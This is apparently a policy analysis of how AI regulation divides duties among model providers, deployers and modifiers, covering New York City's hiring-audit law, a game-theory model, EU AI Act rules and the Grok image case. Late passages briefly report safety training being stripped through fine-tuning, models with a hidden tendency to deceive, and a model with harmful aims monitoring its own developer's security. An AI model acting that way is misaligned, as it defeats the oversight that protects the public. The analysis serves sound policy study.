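The data don't establish that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its managers' judgement carries more weight than the tool, in which case the law would not cover it. It might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it prefers not to publish. The students may also have missed some documents that were too well hidden to find in half an hour, and because they did not submit applications, they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

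Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether the missing document is a violation. Calculating the compliance rate requires knowing how many employers used a covered tool, and that number is missing. Of the 267 employers hiring in the city, 14 posted audits. If only those 14 used a covered tool, every covered employer complied with the audit requirement. If 140 used one, 10% complied. The students would have found the same documents in both cases.

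The employers' replies show how much the law depends on their own judgement. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

That last reply is the study's clearest sign that the law changed conduct, but it is one employer's own account. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because a human reviewer presumably replaced the tool, and the law does not require bias audits of human reviewers.

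The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell University students, so it is weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. However, a later and broader search had a similar result. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to November 2024 and found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage applications, though not all such software falls under the law.

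#### What the audits measured

Employers may have published mainly their good audit results. Wright and colleagues collected 386 published impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

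An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. If publishing a ratio of 0.7 makes a $10 million discrimination claim 10 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of publishing is $1 million, nearly twice the fine for an employer that is certain to be caught. The city could reduce this incentive by protecting employers from being sued over what they publish, or by setting a minimum ratio so that the law punishes the bias.

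Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger set of 116 audits and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

They also found that the numbers often reveal little about bias. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. The effect can be large. Take the 100 women of whom 40 advanced, and add 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women lies between

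40 / (100 + 50) ≈ 0.27 and (40 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 0.60.

Dividing by the men's rate of 0.50 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. On this extreme assumption, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. If the unrecorded applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the recorded ones, the share falls to 28%. The 28% figure is more realistic, and it is still high enough that a published ratio above 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool is fair.

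Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow test data when there is too little historical data, and at least one auditor used scores from a random number generator. More often, the auditor pooled data from several employers that used the same software, which the rules also allow. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even though each employer may set its own cut-off score. As a result, auditors often examine the product, although the law places the duty on the deployer.

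This limits what Local Law 144 can show about deployment duties in general. A law that required every employer to measure its own selection rates might produce better evidence, at least from large employers. At a small employer, a single applicant can change the result substantially. If 20 men and 20 women apply, and 10 men and 8 women advance, the impact ratio is 0.8. If one more or one fewer woman advanced, it would be 0.9 or 0.7. Pooling data across employers makes the sample larger but hides differences between them.

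#### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law. An applicant who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was involved, and applicants who tried to complain might not have got through. When auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department.

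The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential issues. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

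None of the 17 potential issues is a proven violation. Still, both teams reviewed public documents, so better access can't explain the difference. The department had checked the documents badly. Because the auditors relied on public documents too, their figure doesn't show how many employers were using a covered tool without disclosing it.

The department has accepted most of the recommendations. The most useful is a plan to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools, where appropriate, because an inspector could then see how much weight employers give a score in practice. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote their 2025 paper.

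So the law produced some documents and at least one reported change in conduct, but its effect on discrimination is unknown. A difference-in-differences study would need hiring outcomes from before and after July 2023, both for employers the law covers and for employers it doesn't. The city collects no such data and keeps no central archive of audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023, but only 13 were followed by a 2024 report, and some employers overwrote the old report with the new one.

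#### Narrowing the employer's discretion

Some of these faults are easy to fix. A public register of audits, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old reports would help. The employer's power to decide whether the law applies is harder to remove.

Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. Duties would then depend on the system rather than the deployment. More employers would have duties, including some whose tools barely affect their hiring decisions, but an inspector could tell whether the law applied by looking at the software. Bills in the New York state legislature would also close the gap, and would let applicants sue both employers and the firms that develop or sell the tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*.

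Colorado still ties duties to deployment but has lowered the threshold that triggers them. Its draft rules also contain a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision, which Crenshaw wants the state to narrow. The presumption would make it harder for an employer to argue that the duties don't apply once the attorney general is inquiring, but it would not help the attorney general find an employer that has posted nothing.

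### Why regulate the use at all

Despite New York's discouraging experience with one badly enforced law, there is still a case for regulating uses, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare careful drivers taking heavy pickup trucks down a city street at 10 miles per hour with teenagers racing small cars at 90. The small cars are more dangerous because of how people are driving them. Similarly, a small model that helps decide who gets medical care may do more damage than a huge one that never leaves the laboratory.

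They also give a technical reason. A model learns patterns from its training data and may become unreliable when it is used on different data. One trained mainly on English-language records from North American hospitals may do badly in a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa. The hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks are a milder example, since the bias appeared only when they added realistic details about the company and the job.

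The argument is good, but it gives a stronger reason to base duties on how a model is used than to place them on the user. Frazier and Reddie themselves want AI developers to disclose more about their training data, so that an industry body or a government centre can rate how well a model suits different uses. The company that trained the model would have to do most of that work.

The better argument for placing duties on users is that existing law already applies to them. An employer that discriminates is liable whether it uses software, a spreadsheet or a biased manager. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had brought over software that automatically rejected older applicants. The commission could bring the case without an AI statute, but it had to learn what the software was doing, which is hard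 when the discrimination is less blatant.

Legislators can also rely on regulators who already know each sector. Colorado's new law treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's existing rules on insurance algorithms, and lets lenders use the notices that federal credit law requires if these contain the same information. A city may have no alternative to regulating deployment. New York, for example, has power over employers within its borders but not over a software firm based elsewhere.

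### Objections that concern advanced models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulating uses is the wrong first resort for frontier AI. Their best reason, which also supports model-level duties, is that users can rarely detect or correct a model's tendency to deceive. This objection is very strong for severe risks. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so there was no customer who could have had a deployer's duty.

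This argument is much weaker in hiring, because discrimination can be detected from the employer's own records if the employer has enough applicants and notes their sex.

Another objection is that legislators would have to list the dangerous uses in advance. Powerful general-purpose models may make possible scientific, commercial and military activities that nobody has thought of, and most legislators have little time or expertise to devote to the question. Again, this matters mainly for frontier models, since lawmakers have been concerned with hiring, lending and insurance for decades.

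Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a use-based rule could cover some cases that a model-based rule would miss, such as a developer that quietly uses its own model to trade on financial markets. They exclude narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, from their argument.

### Objections that also hold for hiring

Their objections about cost also apply to ordinary uses. Their main example is House Bill 1709, which the Texas legislature considered until mid-March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system that made decisions with a "material impact" on someone's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. Proposals with the same basic framework had appeared in at least a dozen states.

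The bill's definition of "decision" was a problem because it included small choices on the way to the final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, so the business might have to write an impact assessment for posting it. It might need another if it used a language model to help draft the job description.

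The example is slightly unfair because, by their own account, the bill exempted small businesses. It still works for a larger company, and the drafting problem is real, but it can be fixed. Colorado's replacement law excludes advertising, search, spell-checking and tools used only to summarise, translate or draft material for human review, so neither the job advertisement nor the job description would count.

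However, every exclusion gives firms a way to avoid the law. Suppose an employer replaces its scoring tool with one that writes a paragraph about each applicant. If the paragraphs systematically leave out women's management experience, fewer women will get interviews, but the employer could argue that the tool only summarises and is therefore excluded. It is therefore difficult to write one definition that reduces the burden on harmless uses and also makes the law harder to avoid.

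The number of duty-bearers is a harder problem to solve. New York's department could not accurately review even 32 published audits, and Colorado has 0.4 of a full-time post to enforce a law that also covers small organisations and nonprofits. Better funding would help, but no plausible budget would let a state inspect most deployers. The state would have to choose which ones to inspect, for example by starting with the largest employers or with software that many employers share.

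Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the burden to slow the spread of useful AI. They say companies might avoid AI or let only senior managers approve it, and they cite research by Jeffrey Ding finding that general-purpose technologies benefit from decentralised experimentation. The employer that gave up its hiring tools in New York fits this prediction. Whether that was a loss depends on how good the tools were, which the missing data would have shown. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan think impact assessments could be "reasonable and prudent" for decisions about loans or health coverage.

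The last objection is that deployers would have to answer technical questions that even experts sometimes can't. This is partly true in hiring. An employer can count its own rejections, but it can't explain a score that another company's model produced, and it may not know that the model has changed since the last audit. A firm with forty applicants also can't gather enough data to test the tool by itself. The software supplier could test it far more easily because it could draw on applicants from all its customers.

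## Dividing duties between model providers and deployers

The supplier of a hiring tool can test it more cheaply than any one of its customers can, which is a good reason to give the supplier that job. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued more generally in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For AI, this means a duty belongs with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, counting the cost of finding the problem as well as the cost of fixing it.

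### The cheapest preventer depends on the harm

Suppose 500 employers use the same hiring tool, and most of its bias comes from applicants' names. The supplier could strip the names from every application for $50,000, while it would cost the employers $1 million to do it separately at $2,000 each, so the duty to remove names should fall on the supplier. But only the employer can change the cut-off score, and it can do so for almost nothing. The model provider could correct some biases for every tool at once, but it can't foresee all the details that employers add later, and Karvonen and Marks found that those details affect bias. No single company can prevent all the bias at the lowest cost, so the model provider, the supplier and the employer should each have duties.

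The duty to prevent AI from helping with cyberattacks falls more clearly on the provider. The person using the model may be the attacker, and requiring attackers to write a risk assessment would be pointless. Most other users, such as a law firm that summarises contracts, have nothing to prevent. The provider can train the model to refuse, filter its outputs and watch accounts for signs of an attack, which protects every potential victim at once. Potential victims can also secure their own networks, but there are very many of them, and OpenAI's models broke into a test network that had no deliberately planted weakness.

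This holds only while the provider controls the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer filter outputs or close accounts, so its easiest opportunity to prevent harm is before release. If another company then strips out the model's safeguards and distributes the result, that company could have prevented the harm by not doing so.

The principle has two weaknesses. Nobody has reliable figures for most of these costs. The principle also treats each company's effort separately, but a provider may spend less on safety if it expects its customers to spend more.

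### A game between a provider and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study this interaction. A provider, G, builds a general-purpose model and raises its safety from zero to b0. A specialist, D, adapts the model for a particular use and raises its safety from b0 to b1. The finished product earns revenue of r·b1, so a safer product earns more. G receives a share d of the revenue and D receives the rest. Their payoffs are

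U_G = d·r·b1 − c0·b0²

U_D = (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

where c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for each company. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. Either company can also walk away, in which case both get zero.

If r = c0 = c1 = 1 and d = 1/2, G and D split the revenue equally. D moves last, so we solve for its choice first. One more unit of safety brings D 0.5 in revenue and costs it 2 × (b1 − b0), so D stops when these are equal, at b1 − b0 = 0.25. G can predict that D will add 0.25 whatever G does. One more unit of safety also brings G 0.5 and costs it 2 × b0, so G stops at b0 = 0.25. The product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

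Both companies invest less than would be best for the pair, because each pays the full cost of its own improvements but receives only half the revenue from them.

#### A weak floor on the specialist

Now suppose a regulator requires D's finished product to have safety of at least 0.38, below its current 0.50, and requires nothing of G. If G stops investing, so that b0 is zero, D would prefer to stop at 0.25, but the rule requires 0.38. D's payoff is then 0.5 × 0.38 − 0.38² = 0.0456, which is low but better than walking away. G gets half the revenue at no cost, or 0.19, slightly more than the 0.1875 it had before. G therefore invests nothing, and the rule reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.38.

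The 0.38 case applies the paper's formulas but is not one of its examples. With these numbers, any floor on D between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. Below 0.375, G does better by continuing to invest, so the floor has no effect.

If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from G and 1.0 from D, each company raises safety by 0.5 and gets 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5² = 0.25. The product is twice as safe as without regulation, and both companies are better off. The table adds two cases computed from the same formulas.

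| Rule | G's safety (b0) | Final safety (b1) | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| D must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| D must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| G must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| G must reach 0.5 and D 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict safety floor for the deployer alone also produces safety of 1.0. The provider has to contribute about 0.29, because otherwise the deployer would drop out and the provider would earn nothing. A deployer-only rule can therefore work in this model if it is strict, but the provider takes all the profit, so any unexpected cost would drive the deployer out of the market.

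It may seem odd that the companies need a law to reach an outcome they both prefer. The trouble is that D moves last. Once G has invested 0.5, D would do best to stop at 0.75 and take 0.3125, whatever it had promised. G expects this and so doesn't invest 0.5 in the first place. A floor on D makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies call for regulation. (Companies may also have less flattering reasons, such as burdening smaller rivals.)

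The backfiring effect doesn't depend on these numbers. The paper proves that for any fixed split in which both companies get some revenue, there is a floor on D, below the unregulated level of safety, that makes the product less safe. The effect also appears in its simulations of 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In another example, with one provider and three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three uses.

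### Testing the assumptions

The 0.38 case fixes the revenue share at 50%, but in the paper's full game the companies negotiate it after the regulator announces the rule and before they invest. If G's share fell from 50% to 47%, G would earn slightly more by investing than by stopping, and safety would stay at 0.50. If the companies chose the share to maximise their combined payoff, they would settle just below 48%, and the floor of 0.38 would do no damage.

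Regulation can still backfire when the companies negotiate the revenue share, but the damage may be small. In the paper's example, D must reach 0.49 and the companies choose the share that maximizes their combined payoff. G then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The larger drop to 0.38 occurs only if the share is fixed. A fixed share is plausible when a small software firm pays a large provider's list price, but less so when two large companies negotiate a contract.

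#### Safety as one number

In the game, a unit of safety from the deployer is a perfect substitute for a unit from the model provider. This is roughly true of name bias, which either company might remove. It is badly wrong for a hidden tendency to deceive, since the deployer may have no way to find it. A minimum safety requirement on the deployer would then force it to break the law or leave the market, unless it could buy a better model.

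D also can't make the product less safe than it was when G supplied it, because the game requires b1 to be at least b0. Real downstream developers can easily make a product less safe, sometimes by accident. The game therefore leaves out one of the main reasons for regulating them.

#### Safety that earns revenue

In the game, the provider, G, invests in safety because safer products earn more. An employer might pay more for a less biased tool, since it could otherwise face discrimination claims, but the victims of a cyberattack are usually not the provider's customers. If safety earned nothing, G would invest nothing without a law, so a weak floor on D could not lead it to invest less.

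The model's result that both companies gain from strict floors depends on the same assumption, because the gain comes from the extra revenue a safer product brings in. Where the harm falls on outsiders, strict floors would mostly add costs, so a legislator shouldn't expect the companies to welcome them.

#### Compliance that is real

The paper assumes strict penalties, so a company that must reach 0.38 does reach it. Suppose instead that D can appear to comply without doing so. G believes that D will reach 0.38 and invests nothing, but D stops at 0.25, the level that suits it. The product is then half as safe as it was without the law. False compliance does the most damage here when G believes it. If G expected D to cheat, it would keep investing, because its payoff from stopping would be only 0.125.

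The paper has no data on real companies, so it doesn't show that any provider has cut safety spending because a law applied to deployers. It does give legislators a reason to ask what a provider will stop doing once its customers have the duty. New York City's hiring law doesn't test the prediction, because it sets no minimum level of fairness. The EU's AI Act comes closer to the paper's recommendation by placing duties on both model providers and deployers, though it sets few numerical minimums for either.

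### What a provider must tell the next company

A company that builds a system on another firm's model needs to know what the model provider has already done before it can sensibly add to that work. The AI Act requires model providers to give such companies documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. The provider must offer it without being asked and keep it up to date. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

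The Commission's list for downstream companies doesn't include test results. Those belong in a separate technical file that the provider must give the AI Office on request. A software firm could therefore receive everything on the list without learning that the model scores male and female names differently. Every firm that built a hiring tool on the model would have to run its own tests. The provider can't test every use, but it could easily share the results it already has.

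This documentation goes to the software firm. The employer is another step away from the model and depends on whatever the firm includes in its own instructions.

The original AI Act required some providers to cooperate with the next company in the chain, and a 2026 amendment revised that duty. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), when another provider modifies or integrates a high-risk system, the original provider stops being the legal provider but must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. For stand-alone uses such as recruitment, these rules apply from 2 December 2027.

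Technical access is the most valuable part of this duty because a firm that can test the original system doesn't have to rely on a description of it. The law firm describes the duty only for providers of high-risk systems. While legislators were still negotiating, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and allow penalties for breaches. Penalties matter because a small software firm will rarely sue the company whose model its product depends on.

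### When a modifier becomes a provider

A downstream developer that trains a model further may legally become a model provider. The AI Act doesn't specify how much the model must change for this to happen. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

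That is an enormous amount. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, so a modifier would need more than 1.3 × 10^25. Suppose a software firm instead trains the model further on 100,000 past job applications of 1,000 tokens each. Using the same formula as before, this takes

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^8 ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 operations.

The firm is at about 1/50,000 of the threshold. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the test and that it is looking ahead to when companies use more computation for them.

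If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, a fixed threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company modifying Llama 3.1 would reach that threshold with about a quarter of the computation that the normal test requires. A provider that keeps its training computation secret can therefore lower the threshold at which its customers take on a provider's duties.

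A modifier that does cross the threshold must document only its own changes and new training data, and its copyright policy and public summary need cover only that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also meet the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

#### Why a third is a poor measure of risk

The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. But small modifications can change it too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research in which people removed models' safety training at relatively low cost while keeping most of their capabilities. One team secretly trained GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Another found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless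 datasets could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

Capabilities can also improve cheaply after training. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and others of techniques for doing this, such as teaching a model to use tools. Most improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

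Suppose a model is trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A modifier then uses another 1%, or 4 × 10^22 operations, and gets the same benefit as from a fivefold increase in training computation. On some tasks, the model may now perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. But the modifier has used only about a thirtieth of the computation that would make it a provider.

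The Commission has some room to deal with such cases. Its FAQ presents the one-third rule as a fairly firm line, but the guidelines call it only "indicative", and the underlying test covers significant changes in systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing a dangerous model's safeguards meets that test regardless of how much computation it takes. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

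#### Who answers for smaller changes

When a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider seems to remain responsible. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick interprets the guidelines as implying this even when the provider had no part in the modification. It notes an exception for a company that markets the modified model under its own name or trademark.

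Making the original provider responsible for a modified model makes sense if the provider still controls the model. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's online service, the provider holds the weights and can inspect the training data or refuse the job. The guidelines say that control over the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification. Making the original provider responsible makes much less sense when the weights are published, since the provider may not know the modified version exists.

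### Options for regulating downstream developers

There are many downstream developers. According to Williams and colleagues, the Hugging Face platform hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. A regulator can't examine every downstream developer, and most pose little risk.

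One option is to regulate these developers directly by requiring them to register, update the model's documentation, test what they have changed and report incidents. The regulator could then act against a company that had made a model more dangerous without waiting for the original provider. But many small firms would have duties they can't perform well, particularly if they access the model only over the internet and know little about how it works.

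A law could instead make model providers responsible for foreseeable modifications. A provider might have to test how easily others can remove its safeguards, check who its customers are and monitor fine-tuning. Several providers say they already do some of this. This approach keeps the number of regulated companies small, but many of the measures are impractical once the weights are public. Providers might also respond by banning useful modifications or storing large amounts of customer data. And a provider could evade a narrowly written rule by having a subsidiary do the training that the rule prohibits the parent company from doing.

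Governments could also leave the division of duties to voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue those who carelessly harm them. This would burden few developers who cause no harm, but a victim might not be able to prove which company was careless, and compensation comes only after the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, writing duties on model modification into any law on model providers, and imposing direct duties on a few downstream developers if harm continues. They would start with companies that modify an already regulated model. Such a company would have duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reason to think it had raised the risk to an unacceptable level. It would have to register and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that the company had dealt with it.

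This test is better than a threshold of a third of the training compute because it depends on the change that matters. It would still miss many developers who unknowingly weaken safeguards. People who remove safeguards to commit crimes won't register either, though the duty would give a regulator grounds to act once it found them.

Verified cases of harm from modified models were scarce when Williams and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, perhaps because it is hard to trace a harm back to a modification. The AlienChat convictions are a reasonably clear case if rewritten system prompts count as modifications, as they do under the paper's broad definition. AlienChat's developers used almost no computation.

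### Contracts that shift responsibility

Companies in the chain also divide responsibility among themselves. A provider's terms may forbid certain uses, disclaim liability for modifications or include an indemnity, which is a promise by one company to cover the other's losses. Suppose a software firm promises to cover any claim against its model provider, and applicants then win $10 million from the provider. If the firm has only $500,000, the provider must still pay the remaining $9.5 million. If the firm can pay the full amount, the provider loses much of its financial reason to fix the model.

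An indemnity changes who pays for a harm but not who can prevent it. Bargaining power may determine which company indemnifies the other, so the smallest company can end up with the risk it is least able to control.

Some contract terms help prevent harm. An employer could require its supplier to give thirty days' notice before changing the underlying model, and to let the employer rerun its bias tests before the change. The employer could then catch changes in the tool's bias that it did nothing to cause. A&O Shearman advises companies to write the AI Act's cooperation duties into their agreements with suppliers, integrators and resellers. Large employers can probably get such terms, but small ones will usually have to accept the standard contract, so a legal duty to share information is useful.

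A provider can also use its terms to shift duties under the AI Act to another company. According to the guidelines, a provider may clearly exclude the EU from where its model can be distributed or used. If a company obtains the model outside the EU and still sells a product containing it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. It then has to document a model it didn't train, possibly without help from the company that did.

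### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) limits what these contracts can achieve. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product.

Liability doesn't depend on carelessness. An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These rules should help people harmed by a model they can't inspect.

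The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and a foundation model built into a product probably counts as a component. Suppose a defect in a model causes a medical device to injure a patient, and the damages are €100,000. The patient can claim the whole sum from either the device maker or the model provider, and the two companies can then argue about who should bear it. Neither can contract out of its liability to the patient. If the fault lay in how the device maker designed the product around the model, the model provider has a defence.

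Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable for it as a manufacturer. This liability doesn't depend on a compute threshold, so a downstream developer could have it without being a model provider under the AI Act. Organisations that only use a product are generally not liable under the directive, but they may be under other laws.

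The directive offers little help with either of the harms described at the start of this section. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination alone doesn't qualify, so a rejected applicant still has to rely on discrimination law. A company can't use the directive to recover its losses from a cyberattack either. A person injured because an attack shut down a hospital might have a claim, but would have to prove that a model that helped the attacker was defective. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which will protect many hobbyists who modify models.

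### Grok and the company with every role

Companies in a supply chain can blame one another, but sometimes a single corporate group holds all the roles. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in sexualised poses. Grok produced many such images and posted them publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI had developed the model and the chatbot, and also owned X. The group was therefore the model provider and the deployer, and it also operated the platform that distributed the images.

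On the game's assumptions, putting every role in one company should have made Grok safer. A single company keeps all the revenue and pays both costs, so it would raise safety by 0.5 at each stage and reach 1.0 without any regulation. But the game assumes that safety earns revenue. The people harmed by Grok were those in the photographs, who weren't necessarily customers, and the image feature may well have attracted users. Combining the roles prevents the company from blaming another firm, but doesn't make it pay for harm to outsiders.

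Regulators first used platform laws. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers because its power to do so began only that August.

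By then X had responded to public and regulatory pressure within weeks by limiting image generation on the network to paying subscribers and announcing that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. These measures restricted a feature but didn't necessarily change what the model could produce. Sun and colleagues describe a similar problem in Italy in 2023, when the data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the model may still have contained the data.

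#### The EU's new ban

The EU then amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans certain AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The regulation's recitals refer to the widespread use of such systems since the original act but don't mention Grok.

The ban divides responsibility much as the cheapest-preventer principle would. A provider may not market a system intended to produce this material. It also may not market a general image tool if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the tool lacks reasonable safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

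A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that makes ordinary pictures with a poorly safeguarded tool does not break it, even if the tool accidentally produces a prohibited image. This is sensible because the provider can fix the tool and the agency can't. However, what counts as a "reasonable" safeguard is open to dispute, and the ban is too new to show whether it has reduced the number of prohibited images.

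The same regulation changes who supervises a group like xAI. The AI Office already had authority over an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its general-purpose model. That authority now also covers separate companies within one corporate group, with some exceptions, so a group can't avoid it by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The Commission also gains powers over AI systems built into very large platforms. In both cases, its authority covers deployers in the same group as the provider, while national authorities still supervise other deployers.

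For a chatbot inside a very large platform, the Commission starts with the risk assessments and audits that the platform already produces under the Digital Services Act. Officials may have to investigate the same company twice, because they need its consent to use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other.

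## Duties that attach to the firm

When one company trains, tests, uses and sells a model, some of the risk comes from how the company behaves and has little to do with the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose that a frontier AI law select companies and then address everything risky they do. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on developing general-purpose models intended to match or exceed human abilities.

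The $1 billion figure and the choice of research spending are both illustrations. A legislator could instead count only spending on computing power, or combine the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models, and legislators with no technical training can keep track of those companies.

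The total may still be hard to calculate. Suppose a company spends $500 million on researchers and $900 million on data centres that both train models and serve customers. If half of the data-centre cost counts as research, the total is $950 million and the law doesn't apply. If 60% counts, the total is $1.04 billion and the law applies. A regulator would need rules for dividing shared costs, which accountants are used to writing.

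Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. A mild law might only require companies to disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter one might require them to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. A very strict one might regulate them like nuclear power plants, with site licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

Their proposal also avoids having to define a new model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already update model weights almost every week. Under a firm-level law, a company could report at fixed intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially, whether it called the result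 a new model or an update. The company would still have to make the first judgment about which decisions are major.

### Risks that a model rule misses

Some of the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan list don't involve the properties of any model. For example, a foreign government might steal a firm's training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. Testing the firm's models wouldn't reveal the theft, because the theft doesn't change them. Legislators could try to regulate the most dangerous secrets directly, but the law would have to describe those secrets, which might give them away.

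An insider might sabotage the company's safety systems or take control of the process for detecting worrying behaviour in its models. In the second case, the insider could falsify the results so that the company passed every model test. A company might also quietly abolish a committee that had the power to stop a release. This would not change its existing models, but it would make the release of a dangerous model more likely in future.

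Internal deployment creates risks before any customer is involved. If a developer uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the trading strategy, the staff and the other software. The risk may be greater when the model helps build its successors. If a model with harmful aims helps train the next model and also monitors the company's security, a single failure can damage both the new model and the monitoring that should have detected the problem.

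Assessing a whole company also makes it easier to examine how its models interact, because only someone who knows which models the company has will think to test them together.

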